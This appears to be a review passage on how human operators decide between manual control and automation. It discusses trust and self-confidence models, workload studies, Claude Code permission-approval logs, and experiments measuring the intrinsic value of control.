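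In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause. The term suggests that operators should use the automation more. Whether they should depends on how much time and effort it takes to engage the automation, which a log of how often people use it doesn't include.

Engaging automation takes mental effort as well as time. Berg and Sheridan (1985), in *The Impact of Physical and Mental Tasks on Pilot Mental Workload*, had seven qualified pilots fly a simulator whose autopilot needed separate settings for vertical and sideways control. Several said that only the autopilot kept the work manageable when things got busy, but several others said that planning how to use it was worse than the demanding work of flying manually. In the hardest scenario, new instructions eventually arrived every 30 seconds, and although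 pilots were allowed to use the autopilot, the pace usually limited how much they used it. Automation can therefore be hardest to set up when the operator most needs help.

Because these pilots disagreed about the same device, an analyst can't assume that set-up time alone measures the burden of engaging it for every pilot. A pilot who finds the planning exhausting may need a much longer interruption before the autopilot is worth engaging. Kirlik's model includes the set-up delay but not the mental effort.

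Because engaging automation takes time, the best mode also depends on the current one. A helicopter pilot who is flying manually when a 5-second editing job arrives should stay on manual, because engaging the autopilot would take longer than the job. A pilot already on autopilot should leave it on, because the helicopter makes progress while the pilot types. An observer who logged only the job and the mode would see two people choose differently in the same conditions, and might wrongly conclude that they had different preferences or were acting from habit. This is why Kirlik made the current mode part of the state.

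*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* describes a planner that estimates how likely the human is to override the machine. The human takes over when the advantage of manual control exceeds a switching cost divided by that likelihood, so a human who is more inclined to intervene takes over at a smaller advantage. An operator who takes over late could therefore be facing a high switching cost or paying little attention.

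The costs of manual control can be equally misleading. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates the best way to divide a project between a human and an AI system when incidents can come in bursts. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 reduced the human's time in control and increased incidents from about 5.1 to 6.2 in runs that began with the AI in charge. An observer who didn't know about this cost could easily mistake the policy for complacency, although it was optimal for the simulation's objective.

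### What does a match with the optimum prove?

Kirlik's comparison is not a strict test, partly because he could not measure the penalty for delay, P, precisely. He suggests reading it as little more than a ranking of how urgent the editing jobs were. He also doesn't report M for each crew. Without separate measurements of how well each crew flew, the model can fit a crew that always used the autopilot if we assume they were mediocre pilots, and one that never used it if we assume they were good.

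He also built the model after seeing the results, to explain why the designers' prediction had failed. The model explains why no crew followed the designers' strategy, but so does the simpler idea that people settle on a mode and don't think about it much. The small differences in reward make these explanations hard to tell apart. With an 8-second engagement time and no penalty for delays, a crew that ignored the designers' strategy would lose at most 1.7% of its reward, so even crews who cared a lot about points would have had little reason to look for it.

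Another limitation of Kirlik's model is that the pilot in it can't predict how long an editing job will last, because the chance that the job ends in the next second is always the same. Real pilots could often tell a short command from a long one and engage the autopilot only for the long ones. The model can't represent that strategy, so its best policy may not be the best one available to the crews.

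Kirlik uses "policy" for the mathematical solution and "strategy" for what the person actually does, and he does not present the model as an account of how people decide. He argues that skilled operators adapt to their tasks over a long period, so the optimum is a reasonable first guess at how they will eventually behave. The 1993 article accordingly describes the method as a way to predict what a "well-adapted operator" will do. An operator could match the optimum through trial and error, a rule of thumb or advice from a colleague, so a match doesn't show that the operator has the assumed objective in mind.

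A stronger test would shorten the engagement time, change nothing else, and see whether crews started to switch for editing jobs. Kirlik reports no such experiment. The closest later evidence comes from a task in which switching took a single key press. In *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020), 63 people steered a circle along a scrolling line, either with the arrow keys or by letting the software do it. The experimenters made each mode fail to carry out some of its commands, and set the capability of each at one of five levels from 30% to 70%. Each of the 25 combinations lasted 40 seconds.

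People used the automation more when it was more capable and when their manual control was less capable. This is roughly what Kirlik's approach would predict when engaging the automation takes almost no time or effort. But the experimenters did not vary the time or effort needed to switch, and no second task interrupted the steering, so the results can't show whether people weigh set-up time against the length of an interruption.

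The participants weren't perfect optimisers. They switched more often when both modes were poor, although someone who knew which was better would have chosen it and kept using it. They had to discover the success rates by trying each mode, so some of this switching may have been sensible exploration. They may also have switched out of frustration, with each failure making the other mode look more appealing.

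Other experiments have found errors that engagement costs can't explain. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), people underused good decision aids and overused poor ones. The effort of consulting an aid might explain the underuse, but it would also discourage people from using a poor aid, so it makes the overuse harder to explain. The study suggests that people generally misjudge how much weight to give an aid's advice. Poorly calibrated trust and confidence are a possible cause, though the study's results only partly support this.

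## How do trust, self-confidence and workload shape the choice?

Kirlik's calculation assumes a pilot who knows how well each mode performs. Most operators have to estimate this, and a separate line of research treats trust in the automation and self-confidence in manual control as those estimates. In its simplest form, the theory is that operators use the automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence.

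### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments that Lee (1992) ran on a simulated orange juice plant at the University of Illinois, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch easily between the two. One subsystem failed from time to time. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control.

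When something failed, trust dropped over several trials rather than all at once. In the second experiment, Lee fitted people's use of the three controllers with a time series model, which predicts each trial partly from earlier ones. Trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. In a third experiment, the model also worked with different faults, and the personal biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

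Those percentages are for the whole model, so they overstate how well the difference between trust and self-confidence alone predicts the choice. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, note that use of the automatic controllers also depended on whether the operator was already using them. Operators mostly stayed in one mode, so a model that ignored trust and predicted that they would stay in their current mode would often be right.

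The comparison between trust and self-confidence also seems to be uneven. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that when faults impaired manual control, very few operators switched to automatic, and some carried on by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. Perhaps manual failures reduce self-confidence less than automation failures reduce trust. But operators had little alternative when automatic control was impossible, so the two situations weren't equivalent.

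### Two estimates, both fallible

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that the reliability of an automated aid matters only in comparison with the operator's own. An operator who expects to be right 80% of the time has no reason to start relying on an aid whose accuracy has risen from 60% to 75%. This could explain why some experiments find that people rely more on better automation and others find no effect.

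Operators can misjudge both the machine's performance and their own. In one experiment, before seeing either at work, people expected a machine to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and another person to make about 46. People also tend to overrate their own performance.

In a related experiment, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether a soldier was hidden there. An automated detector then gave its answer. At the end, the students chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten random trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among those who had just learned that the detector had done far better, 81% still chose their own answers.

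Overconfidence can't easily explain this, since the students had seen both scores. About 23% of participants in one of these experiments said they trusted the detector less than themselves, but others gave reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as fairness. Students also had little money at stake, since one who was right 70% of the time would lose only 75 cents on average by turning down a detector that was right 85% of the time.

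When the detector gave its answer first, people were instead more likely to accept its mistakes than to reject its correct answers. The same people might therefore seem to trust automation too much or too little, depending on when it gives its answer.

### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee turned the comparison into a model that can be run step by step. It builds on decision field theory, in which a preference grows over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. They extended the theory from a single decision to a series of linked decisions, because the mode an operator chooses now affects what he or she can learn before the next one.

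Each mode has a capability, a number for how well it currently performs. The operator holds a belief about each capability and updates it at every step. If the operator can see how the mode is performing, the rule is:

new belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) / b1

The number b1 is at least 1 and describes the display. At 1 the operator learns the true capability immediately, and at 10 the belief closes a tenth of the gap at each step. If the operator can't see how the mode is performing, the belief drifts back towards its starting point:

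new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / b0

Trust and self-confidence then follow the beliefs, with a further lag:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief about the automation + noise

new self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × belief about manual control + noise

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and a small s means that these attitudes change slowly. The operator's preference for the automation is the difference between them:

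preference = trust − self-confidence

Finally, an operator in manual mode switches to autonomous mode only when the preference rises above a threshold θ, and switches back only when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

### How a fault can outlast its repair

Suppose manual capability is 0.7 and the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.7 throughout. The automation's capability is 0.8, falls to 0.2 for three steps because of a fault, and then returns to 0.8. The operator can always see how the automation is performing. With b1 = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, which are values Gao and Lee used, and with no noise, the model gives:

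| Step | Automation's capability | Belief about it | Trust | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Autonomous |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Autonomous |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.05 | Autonomous |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Autonomous |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.31 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.24 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.65 | −0.05 | Manual |
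| 20 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Manual |

The operator keeps using the automation for three steps of the fault, then switches to manual just as the fault is repaired. By step 20, everything except the mode is as it was at step 0. The automation is better than manual control and the operator knows it, but a preference of 0.10 isn't enough to cross the upper threshold. An observer who compared steps 0 and 20 would see the same person make opposite choices in the same conditions, with the same beliefs.

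Noise shortens this memory. Gao and Lee appear to have used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both trust and self-confidence. They give 0.1 as the variance, but their thresholds are consistent only if it is the standard deviation. Noise of that size would typically make this operator switch back to the automation within about ten steps of trust recovering. If the two modes were equally good, either choice would last longer.

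### The learning trap

In the table, the operator could watch the automation recover while working by hand. Some kinds of automation allow this. Air traffic controllers, for example, can see how well the radar is working even when they don't act on it. But people can only find out whether a photocopier's sorting function works by using it.

If the automation in the example were like the photocopier, the operator would stop learning about it at step 4. With b0 = 50, the value Gao and Lee used, belief would close only 2% of the remaining gap to its starting value at each step. It would take about 34 steps to reach 0.54, which the operator who could watch reached in one. This recovery is only a drift back to the operator's initial belief, not learning. Someone who began with a low opinion of the automation would drift towards that opinion and might never discover that it was wrong.

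In Gao and Lee's simulations, simulated operators returned to repaired automation sooner when they could observe it from manual mode. Gao and Lee suggest this may explain why trust in an automatic pump never fully recovered in one experiment, while people in other experiments went back to repaired automation without delay. They didn't test the explanation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

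Likewise, an operator who leaves everything to the machine learns nothing about his or her own manual performance. In the plant data that Gao and Lee analysed, self-confidence rose markedly when faults in the automation led people to use manual control.

### How well the model fits

The data came from an experiment by K. A. See in which 24 people ran a version of the juice plant. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in autonomous mode. Faults affected either automatic or manual control and grew larger from trial to trial. Some people heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard uninformative noise.

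Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and compared the time these operators spent in autonomous mode with the time real participants spent in it. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so this result was not a prediction.

They also changed one parameter at a time in the condition with the 79% fit, which better indicates which parts of the model matter. Removing the gap between the thresholds cut the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators then kept switching modes, whereas real ones usually spent a whole trial in one. Removing the lag in belief raised the fit to 80%, and removing the extra lag in trust lowered it only to 77%. They don't report removing both lags together. The choices are therefore good evidence that people need a sizeable reason to switch, but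 weak evidence that slow-changing trust keeps them from switching. The evidence that trust changes slowly comes mainly from people's ratings, which the model tracked fairly well.

Across the simulated operators as a group, the thresholds produce a smooth choice model:

probability of using the automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (preference + 0.09)))

When trust equals self-confidence, the curve gives a 61% chance of using the automation. A preference of 0.3 raises the chance to 88%, and a preference of −0.3 lowers it to 25%. The same curve could describe people who make a new decision each time with some randomness, so a good fit doesn't show that history is irrelevant.

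### Does a heavier workload make people hand over?

Dzindolet and colleagues expect busier operators to use more automation, because each extra task makes it harder to do another by hand. They cite an experiment in which people relied too much on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to do.

Experiments at Colorado State University gave less clear-cut results. In the first experiment in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), 150 students dispatched trucks when they were full while matching the codes on packages. They could turn on an alert that told them when to dispatch and was correct on about 86% of trials. Making the codes harder to match worsened performance on both tasks and raised the students' workload ratings. But use of the alert hardly differed between the easy and hard versions (60% and 55%, a gap well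 within chance), and self-confidence hardly differed either.

The students who never turned on the alert had much more self-confidence than trust, and those who always turned it on had the smallest gap between the two. That fits the comparison theory, but Patton asked for the ratings after the students had chosen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choices.

In the second experiment, 50 people had to spot one hostile ship among 5 to 20 and could use an aid that highlighted suspects. They used the aid in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20, but the difference across the four levels of difficulty was not statistically significant. How often people used the aid was practically unrelated to how well they did without it.

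The third experiment, with 86 people, used a wider range of difficulty. Use of the aid rose from 45% with 2 ships to 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Patton also tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed by showing people either 2 or 28 ships first, but both groups found 15 ships about equally hard. Patton concludes that perceived workload influences automation use, but people's ratings of difficulty had almost no correlation with their use of the aid (−0.009).

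Trust minus self-confidence predicted use better, with a correlation of 0.32, but this explains only about a tenth of the variance. On average, both this difference and use rose with the number of ships. A harder task may therefore encourage people to hand over partly because it makes them doubt themselves. If so, designers can't count on people accepting optional help with a difficult job, since they may not notice that their performance has got worse.

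### Predicting individual drivers

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. Drivers could switch self-driving on or off whenever they liked. At some junctions they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. Construction zones along the route made the driving more complex.

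Each mental state follows the same kind of equation, updated every second. For trust it is:

next trust = a × current trust + b × complexity + c

Complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The parameter *a* determines how long a disturbance affects trust. If *a* is 0.99, half the effect remains after 69 seconds. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third.

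The model predicted the mode correctly more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers, but drivers often stayed in one mode for long periods, which made the mode easier to predict. For three of the 13, no threshold was crossed, so the model was right simply by predicting that they would never switch. Crossing the workload threshold mattered for only one driver, perhaps because there was no second task to keep drivers busy.

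For the seven drivers whom the model described well, Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Its predictions were more than 80% accurate for four drivers but only about 40% accurate for two others.

The model also leaves out both effects that the current mode has in Gao and Lee's account. It uses the same thresholds for engaging and disengaging the automation, and mental states change in the same way whether the person or the car is driving, so a learning trap is impossible. The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, but trust still fell on average in construction zones, so drivers were reacting to the scene as well as to the automation's record.

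### What approval logs can show

Much larger records of similar choices now exist outside the laboratory. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to write and run software for its user. In early 2026 it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 chose it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for those with about ten sessions.

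The rise in interruptions needn't mean that trust fell, because users who switch from approving each action to approving everything in advance can no longer refuse a bad action and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic suggests that the gradual move to automatic approval reflects growing trust, which is plausible. Approving actions one by one is also a good way to avoid the learning trap, because users see what the program would do before they give it more freedom.

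But the logs measure reliance, which could have risen for reasons other than trust. Everyone starts with manual approval, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may take on different work. People who found the program unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group even if nobody's trust had changed.

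Manual approval isn't good evidence of distrust either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Since most requests are harmless, a careful reviewer might approve just as many. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

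The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Still, many people who were supposedly checking every action were relying on the program. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make automatic approval, with a check that blocks risky actions, the default on several plans. This will make newer logs even harder to interpret, because many people will now be in a more autonomous mode without having chosen it.

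### Rivals to an objective, or part of one?

Trust and self-confidence can supply the beliefs that an objective needs. If both are expressed as probabilities of success, an operator who minimises the simple cost of time and failure will choose autonomous mode when:

trust − self-confidence > −(time saved by the automation / failure price)

In the invented gripper example, autonomous mode saved 20 seconds. With a failure penalty of 200 seconds, the operator should use it unless trust is more than 0.1 below self-confidence. With a penalty of 50 seconds, the allowable gap rises to 0.4. Using whichever mode seems more reliable is the special case where both take equally long, or where failure matters so much that time is irrelevant.

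Gao and Lee's model leaves out the time saved and the penalty for failure. The original decision field theory included payoffs for each outcome, but in their version the preference depends only on how capable each mode seems. The model can therefore describe how an operator's beliefs change, but not what the operator would give up to avoid a failure.

The two thresholds are harder to reconcile with the objective, which has only one. A penalty for switching modes would create a second, but with a failure penalty of 200 seconds, each switch would need a penalty equivalent to at least 54 seconds to produce a gap as wide as Gao and Lee's. This estimate is rough because capability in their model isn't strictly a probability of success. Such a switching penalty seems too large for a plant where people could change modes easily, so habit or a reluctance to reconsider probably plays some part.

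Because of the learning trap, operators who planned ahead would sometimes try the automation just to find out whether it had improved, accepting a worse result now so they could choose better later. Gao and Lee's simulated operators never do this deliberately. If real operators do, a few of their choices will look like mistakes to an observer who counts only the time and risk of the current subtask.

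## Do people value control for its own sake?

The objective so far includes only time, failures and the trouble of engaging the automation. But an operator may also like being in charge, and do a subtask by hand even when the machine would be quicker, safer and no more trouble. Economists distinguish the instrumental value of control, which is the improvement in results it brings, from its intrinsic value, which is what people would give up to have control even if it didn't improve results. If operators place a large intrinsic value on control, an objective that includes only time and failures will explain their choices incorrectly, and may overstate how much they care about failures.

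### Letting users tune the help

Some people with severe motor impairments steer a robotic arm with a joystick. This is slow, so designers add software that helps. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, suspected that users of such arms care about comfort and independence as well as speed, and doubted that anyone could write down the exact cost function. They left the function unspecified and had users do the optimising by adjusting the amount of help until they were satisfied. Four of the 17 participants had spinal cord injuries.

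The arm used shared control, combining the software's command, weighted by α, with the user's, which had the remaining weight. The software predicted which object the user was reaching for, and α rose with its confidence in the prediction. Confidence was higher when the user's commands agreed with the software's and when the arm was close to the object. Three numbers determined how much the software helped: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it peaked, and the maximum α. Users asked for "more" or "a little less", and an experimenter adjusted the numbers.

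Before tuning, everyone had steered the arm with no help and with minimum, medium and maximum help. They then tuned the level of help once for each of two tasks, reaching for an object to grasp and reaching into a bowl to scoop, for 34 rounds in all. Shared control normally gives an observer no separate decisions to log, but here each person's final setting counts as one.

In seven of the 34 rounds, people were slower with their own setting than with maximum help, by at least one standard error. In 14 rounds, they switched more often between the joystick's modes, each of which controls different movements of the arm. Gopinath and colleagues treat these switches as a rough measure of effort. They conclude that people weren't simply minimising time or effort, since everyone had tried maximum help and could have asked for it.

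Those counts are weaker evidence than they seem. With three trials per setting, random variation would make a person's own setting look slower by that margin in about a fifth of rounds, or about seven of the 34, even if the two settings were equally fast. A count of 14 rounds out of 34 would also be unsurprising if the settings took equal effort.

The change between the two tasks is more convincing evidence. The uninjured people asked for less help on the second task and did worse with their new setting, despite having had more practice. The people with spinal cord injuries asked for more help and did better. So the uninjured group seems to have given up some performance for control, or for something that comes with it.

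One benefit of control is protection from the software's mistakes. Each task offered two objects to reach for, and strong help towards the wrong one is worse than none. On average, participants rated the software 5.1 out of 7 for perceiving their goals accurately, but their ratings varied widely. The performance measures cover time and joystick switches, not how often the arm headed for the wrong object, so they can't show whether a person turned down the help to prevent this or because they enjoyed steering.

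### Putting a price on control

To measure the intrinsic value of control, an experiment must make people give something up to keep control, and must rule out that they kept it because they expected to do better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for this and found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its instrumental benefit. Other experiments measured how much chance of success people gave up to keep control, which is easier to compare with an operator's choices.

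In a working paper, *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) gave each participant ten logic questions and a partner with a different set. The participant made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she later answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. Before learning about the bets, she looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The researchers therefore knew which bet she thought was better.

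Participants who maximised their earnings and judged the odds accurately would have bet on themselves half the time. Given their actual beliefs, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.3% of choices, but they did so in 59.9%. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over half, and Owens and colleagues attribute the rest to a taste for control. This taste had the most effect when a participant's two estimates of the odds were within 10 percentage points of each other. In those cases, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their beliefs implied.

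On average, participants gave up between 3 and 6 percentage points of success to keep control. The range reflects different ways of treating people whose choices fit several premiums. That was worth $0.62 to $1.19, or 8% to 15% of their average earnings from a bet. But by the stricter method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent paid nothing for control, 18 paid for it, and six paid to avoid it.

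Participants had their own estimates on the screen when they chose, which may have embarrassed some of them into taking the better bet. Another 22 people, who never gave estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) reported this higher figure in the journal version, against 56.4% predicted from beliefs. Operators rarely have probabilities in front of them when they choose a mode, so the higher figure may be the better guide to their choices.

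The partner in that experiment was a person. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, offered people algorithms instead and found a much larger premium. Their 50 participants chose between two shapes. In half the trials the right shape won £10, and in the other half it avoided a £10 loss. The right shape was random, so nobody could expect to pick it more than half the time, and participants had 120 practice trials to notice this. They could then pay an algorithm to choose for them, and the screen showed its success rate and fee.

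The algorithm was the better option on half the trials, but participants used it on 29%. They chose for themselves on almost half the trials where they should have delegated, but delegated on only 5% of the trials where they shouldn't have. When there was money to win, choosing for themselves was worth £5 on average, but they became indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15. When there was money to lose, the premium was £4.18. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, and correcting for this belief reduces the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53.

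With £10 at stake, £2.50 equals 25 percentage points of success, at least four times the premium that Owens and colleagues measured. Some of the difference may be because participants doubted the success rates on the screen. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants about their own accuracy, but assumed that they believed the displayed rates. Someone who has spent 120 trials failing to find a rule could reasonably doubt that an algorithm gets 80% or 90% right. If participants believed it had only half its stated advantage over guessing, the £2.50 premium would shrink to about 90p, or 9 percentage points.

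On average, participants accurately estimated how well they had delegated, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that they knew control was costing them money. But across individuals, these estimates correlated only modestly with how well people had actually delegated (0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses), so many participants may not have known how much money they were giving up.

### When people give control away

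People can also be glad to hand over decisions. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people assemble Lego kits with a human assistant and a mobile robot that fetched parts, and varied who assigned the tasks. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned every task, and least willing when they had to do all the assigning themselves. The researchers had expected people to be happiest when they chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest.

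| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

These participants took almost six minutes longer with full control and about two minutes longer with partial control, and they also had to put effort into planning. One wrote, "Comparing times and planning for three agents was a headache for me." Someone willing to accept an extra minute and a half for partial control might still have preferred the robot to do the assigning, because partial control took longer than that. The ratings therefore suggest that most people placed a fairly low value on this kind of control, but they don't show that the value was zero. At least one participant objected to taking the thinking away from workers, calling it "soul-sucking."

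Participants gave up control over who did which task, but they still fetched and built by hand. An operator could likewise be happy to let a planner assign the modes and still want to do certain subtasks personally. When participants could choose their own tasks, they took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them.

Another 24 people worked with a human co-leader who pretended to draw up the schedule, which the same software actually produced. They felt more liked and appreciated by the human than the first group did by the robot. But who assigned the tasks made no significant difference to their willingness to work with the co-leader again. If anything, people were more willing to give this authority to a machine than to a person.

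That result doesn't fit easily with algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they perform better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Someone who reacts this way might reject the algorithm because they judge its future accuracy harshly, without caring who is in control. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists agency and control as one possible cause among several.

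Later experiments have found preferences both for and against algorithms, and researchers now also write of "algorithm appreciation". *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) tries to separate doubts about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of using it. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. However, they were judging finished answers, so the experiment did not involve giving up control.

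*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported algorithm aversion rates of 45.1% in the general public and 44.4% at West Point, the US military academy. But the experiment counted any rejection of correct advice as aversion, and participants couldn't check the advice in the harder rounds. Someone with no feelings about algorithms but reasonable doubts about this one would also have rejected some correct advice. These rates therefore don't measure the share of people who dislike giving up control.

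In 2025, researchers at Stanford surveyed workers on which of their tasks they would like AI agents to take over. The answers are stated preferences, whereas choosing a mode reveals a preference through action. A worker who wants to keep a task may enjoy it, expect the agent to do it badly or fear for their job, and gives up nothing by saying so. A survey can therefore suggest which tasks people feel strongly about, but not how many seconds or failures they would accept to keep them.

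### Other reasons to stay in control

Overconfidence is the easiest alternative explanation to check, because researchers can ask people how well they expect to do. It accounted for about two thirds of the excess self-reliance in the quiz experiment and for 65p of each premium in the shapes experiment. Without such a question, an observer would have attributed all of this to a taste for control. An observer could just as easily make the opposite mistake about the students mentioned earlier, who preferred payment for their own answers even after learning that a detector had done much better. They may have been paying for control rather than misjudging their ability. Owens and colleagues add that losing money through a mistaken belief clearly makes a person worse off, but spending it on control may not, which matters for whether a planner should honour the preference.

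A person may also prefer manual mode because the work is fun. One of Gombolay and colleagues' participants wanted to choose tasks because some were more enjoyable than others, even if the job took slightly longer. Enjoyment can't explain the quiz results, because participants answered all ten of their questions whichever bets they chose, and the bets affected only whose answer determined their pay. It could explain some of the shapes results, because people who delegated only watched a message saying that the adviser was choosing.

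Operators who want to learn or keep up their skills have a good reason to work by hand now and then. The value of doing so is instrumental, because practice improves later performance, but someone looking at one subtask at a time would see only an operator choosing the slower mode. Neither of the experiments that put a price on control gave participants much reason to practise. In the shapes experiment there was no skill to acquire, no pair of shapes appeared twice, and participants got no feedback once delegation began. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may like choosing because it usually teaches them something, and that the liking persists where there is nothing to learn. If so, experienced operators might keep taking over from a machine long after the practice has stopped being useful.

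Responsibility for errors could make people more or less willing to delegate. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* presents a model that allows for both, since delegating can mean a loss of control or relief from blame. If people in the shapes experiment had wanted someone else to answer for their losses, one would expect them to delegate more when they could lose money than when they could win it, but they delegated about as often in both cases. However, their choices affected nobody else, and nobody was going to complain. An operator whose supervisor blames them for the robot's mistakes may take over for that reason alone, while one who can blame the robot may let it run autonomously. An objective could represent this with a different penalty for failure in each mode. The difference would matter most when failure was likely, whereas a liking for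 control would add the same penalty to every autonomous subtask.

People may also prefer control because they are less sure what to expect from a partner or a machine than from themselves, and dislike that uncertainty. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants how confident the partner was, how the partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly. The overall effect of control on choices fell from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4, but the average premium calculated person by person rose. They attribute the discrepancy to a few participants who repeatedly paid to avoid control, and conclude that dislike of uncertainty doesn't fully explain the premium. The group that received the most information had only 26 people, so the evidence is thin.

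### How a taste for control changes the failure price

Suppose that an operator would accept a slightly higher chance of failure in order to stay involved. Choosing manual mode then implies a failure price of at least:

extra time / (reduction in probability of failure + control premium)

In Robinson's single-object scene, the lowest failure price without a control premium was 24 / 0.1 = 240 seconds. With a control premium of 3 to 6 percentage points, as in the quiz experiment, it falls to between 150 and 185 seconds. With a premium of 25 points, as in the shapes experiment, it falls to 69 seconds, not much longer than another attempt at the pick. The lower figures hold only if people who gave up a chance of money for control would give up the same chance of a successful pick, which nobody has tested.

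However, Robinson's operators didn't seem to want as much control as possible. With a single object, they could have chosen the object as well as the angle without taking longer or failing more often, but they usually didn't. Setting the position as well would have taken five more seconds with a single object and nine more with several, with no more failures, but the most common choice was still to set only the angle. A typical operator therefore valued the extra involvement at less than five seconds of their time, if at all.

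Operators may have wanted only some part in the result. *Don't patronize me!* discusses a preference for authorship, and cites evidence that people will use an algorithm that is much better than them only if they can have a small effect on its prediction. Setting the angle would satisfy an operator with this preference, who would gain nothing from further inputs. The preference would make full autonomy less attractive without changing the ranking of the other five settings. It would therefore distort only the 240-second estimate, which comes from the comparison with full autonomy.

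## How are an operator's weights estimated from choices?

Robinson reported only the most common choice in each scene, so his results could put a bound on the weight given to failure but not estimate it. Choices that vary are more informative. For example, an operator who works by hand 73% of the time in the same conditions is probably close to indifferent between the modes. An observer can use a choice model to estimate the weights from such frequencies.

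### The logistic model

The simplest choice model for two options is the logistic model. It gives each mode a cost, which is a weighted sum of the things the operator might care about:

cost = time weight × seconds + failure weight × probability of failure + effort weight × manual inputs + switching weight × switches

The probability of choosing manual mode depends on the difference between the two costs:

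probability of manual = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = cost of autonomous mode − cost of manual mode

If the two modes have equal costs, D is 0 and the operator chooses manual half the time. As the cost of autonomous mode rises relative to manual, the probability of choosing manual rises along an S-shaped curve, reaching 73% when D is 1 and 95% when D is 3. Gao and Lee's simulated operators followed the same kind of curve, with trust and self-confidence in place of costs. D equals the log-odds of choosing manual, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the manual share to the autonomous share, so an observer who knows the shares can calculate D.

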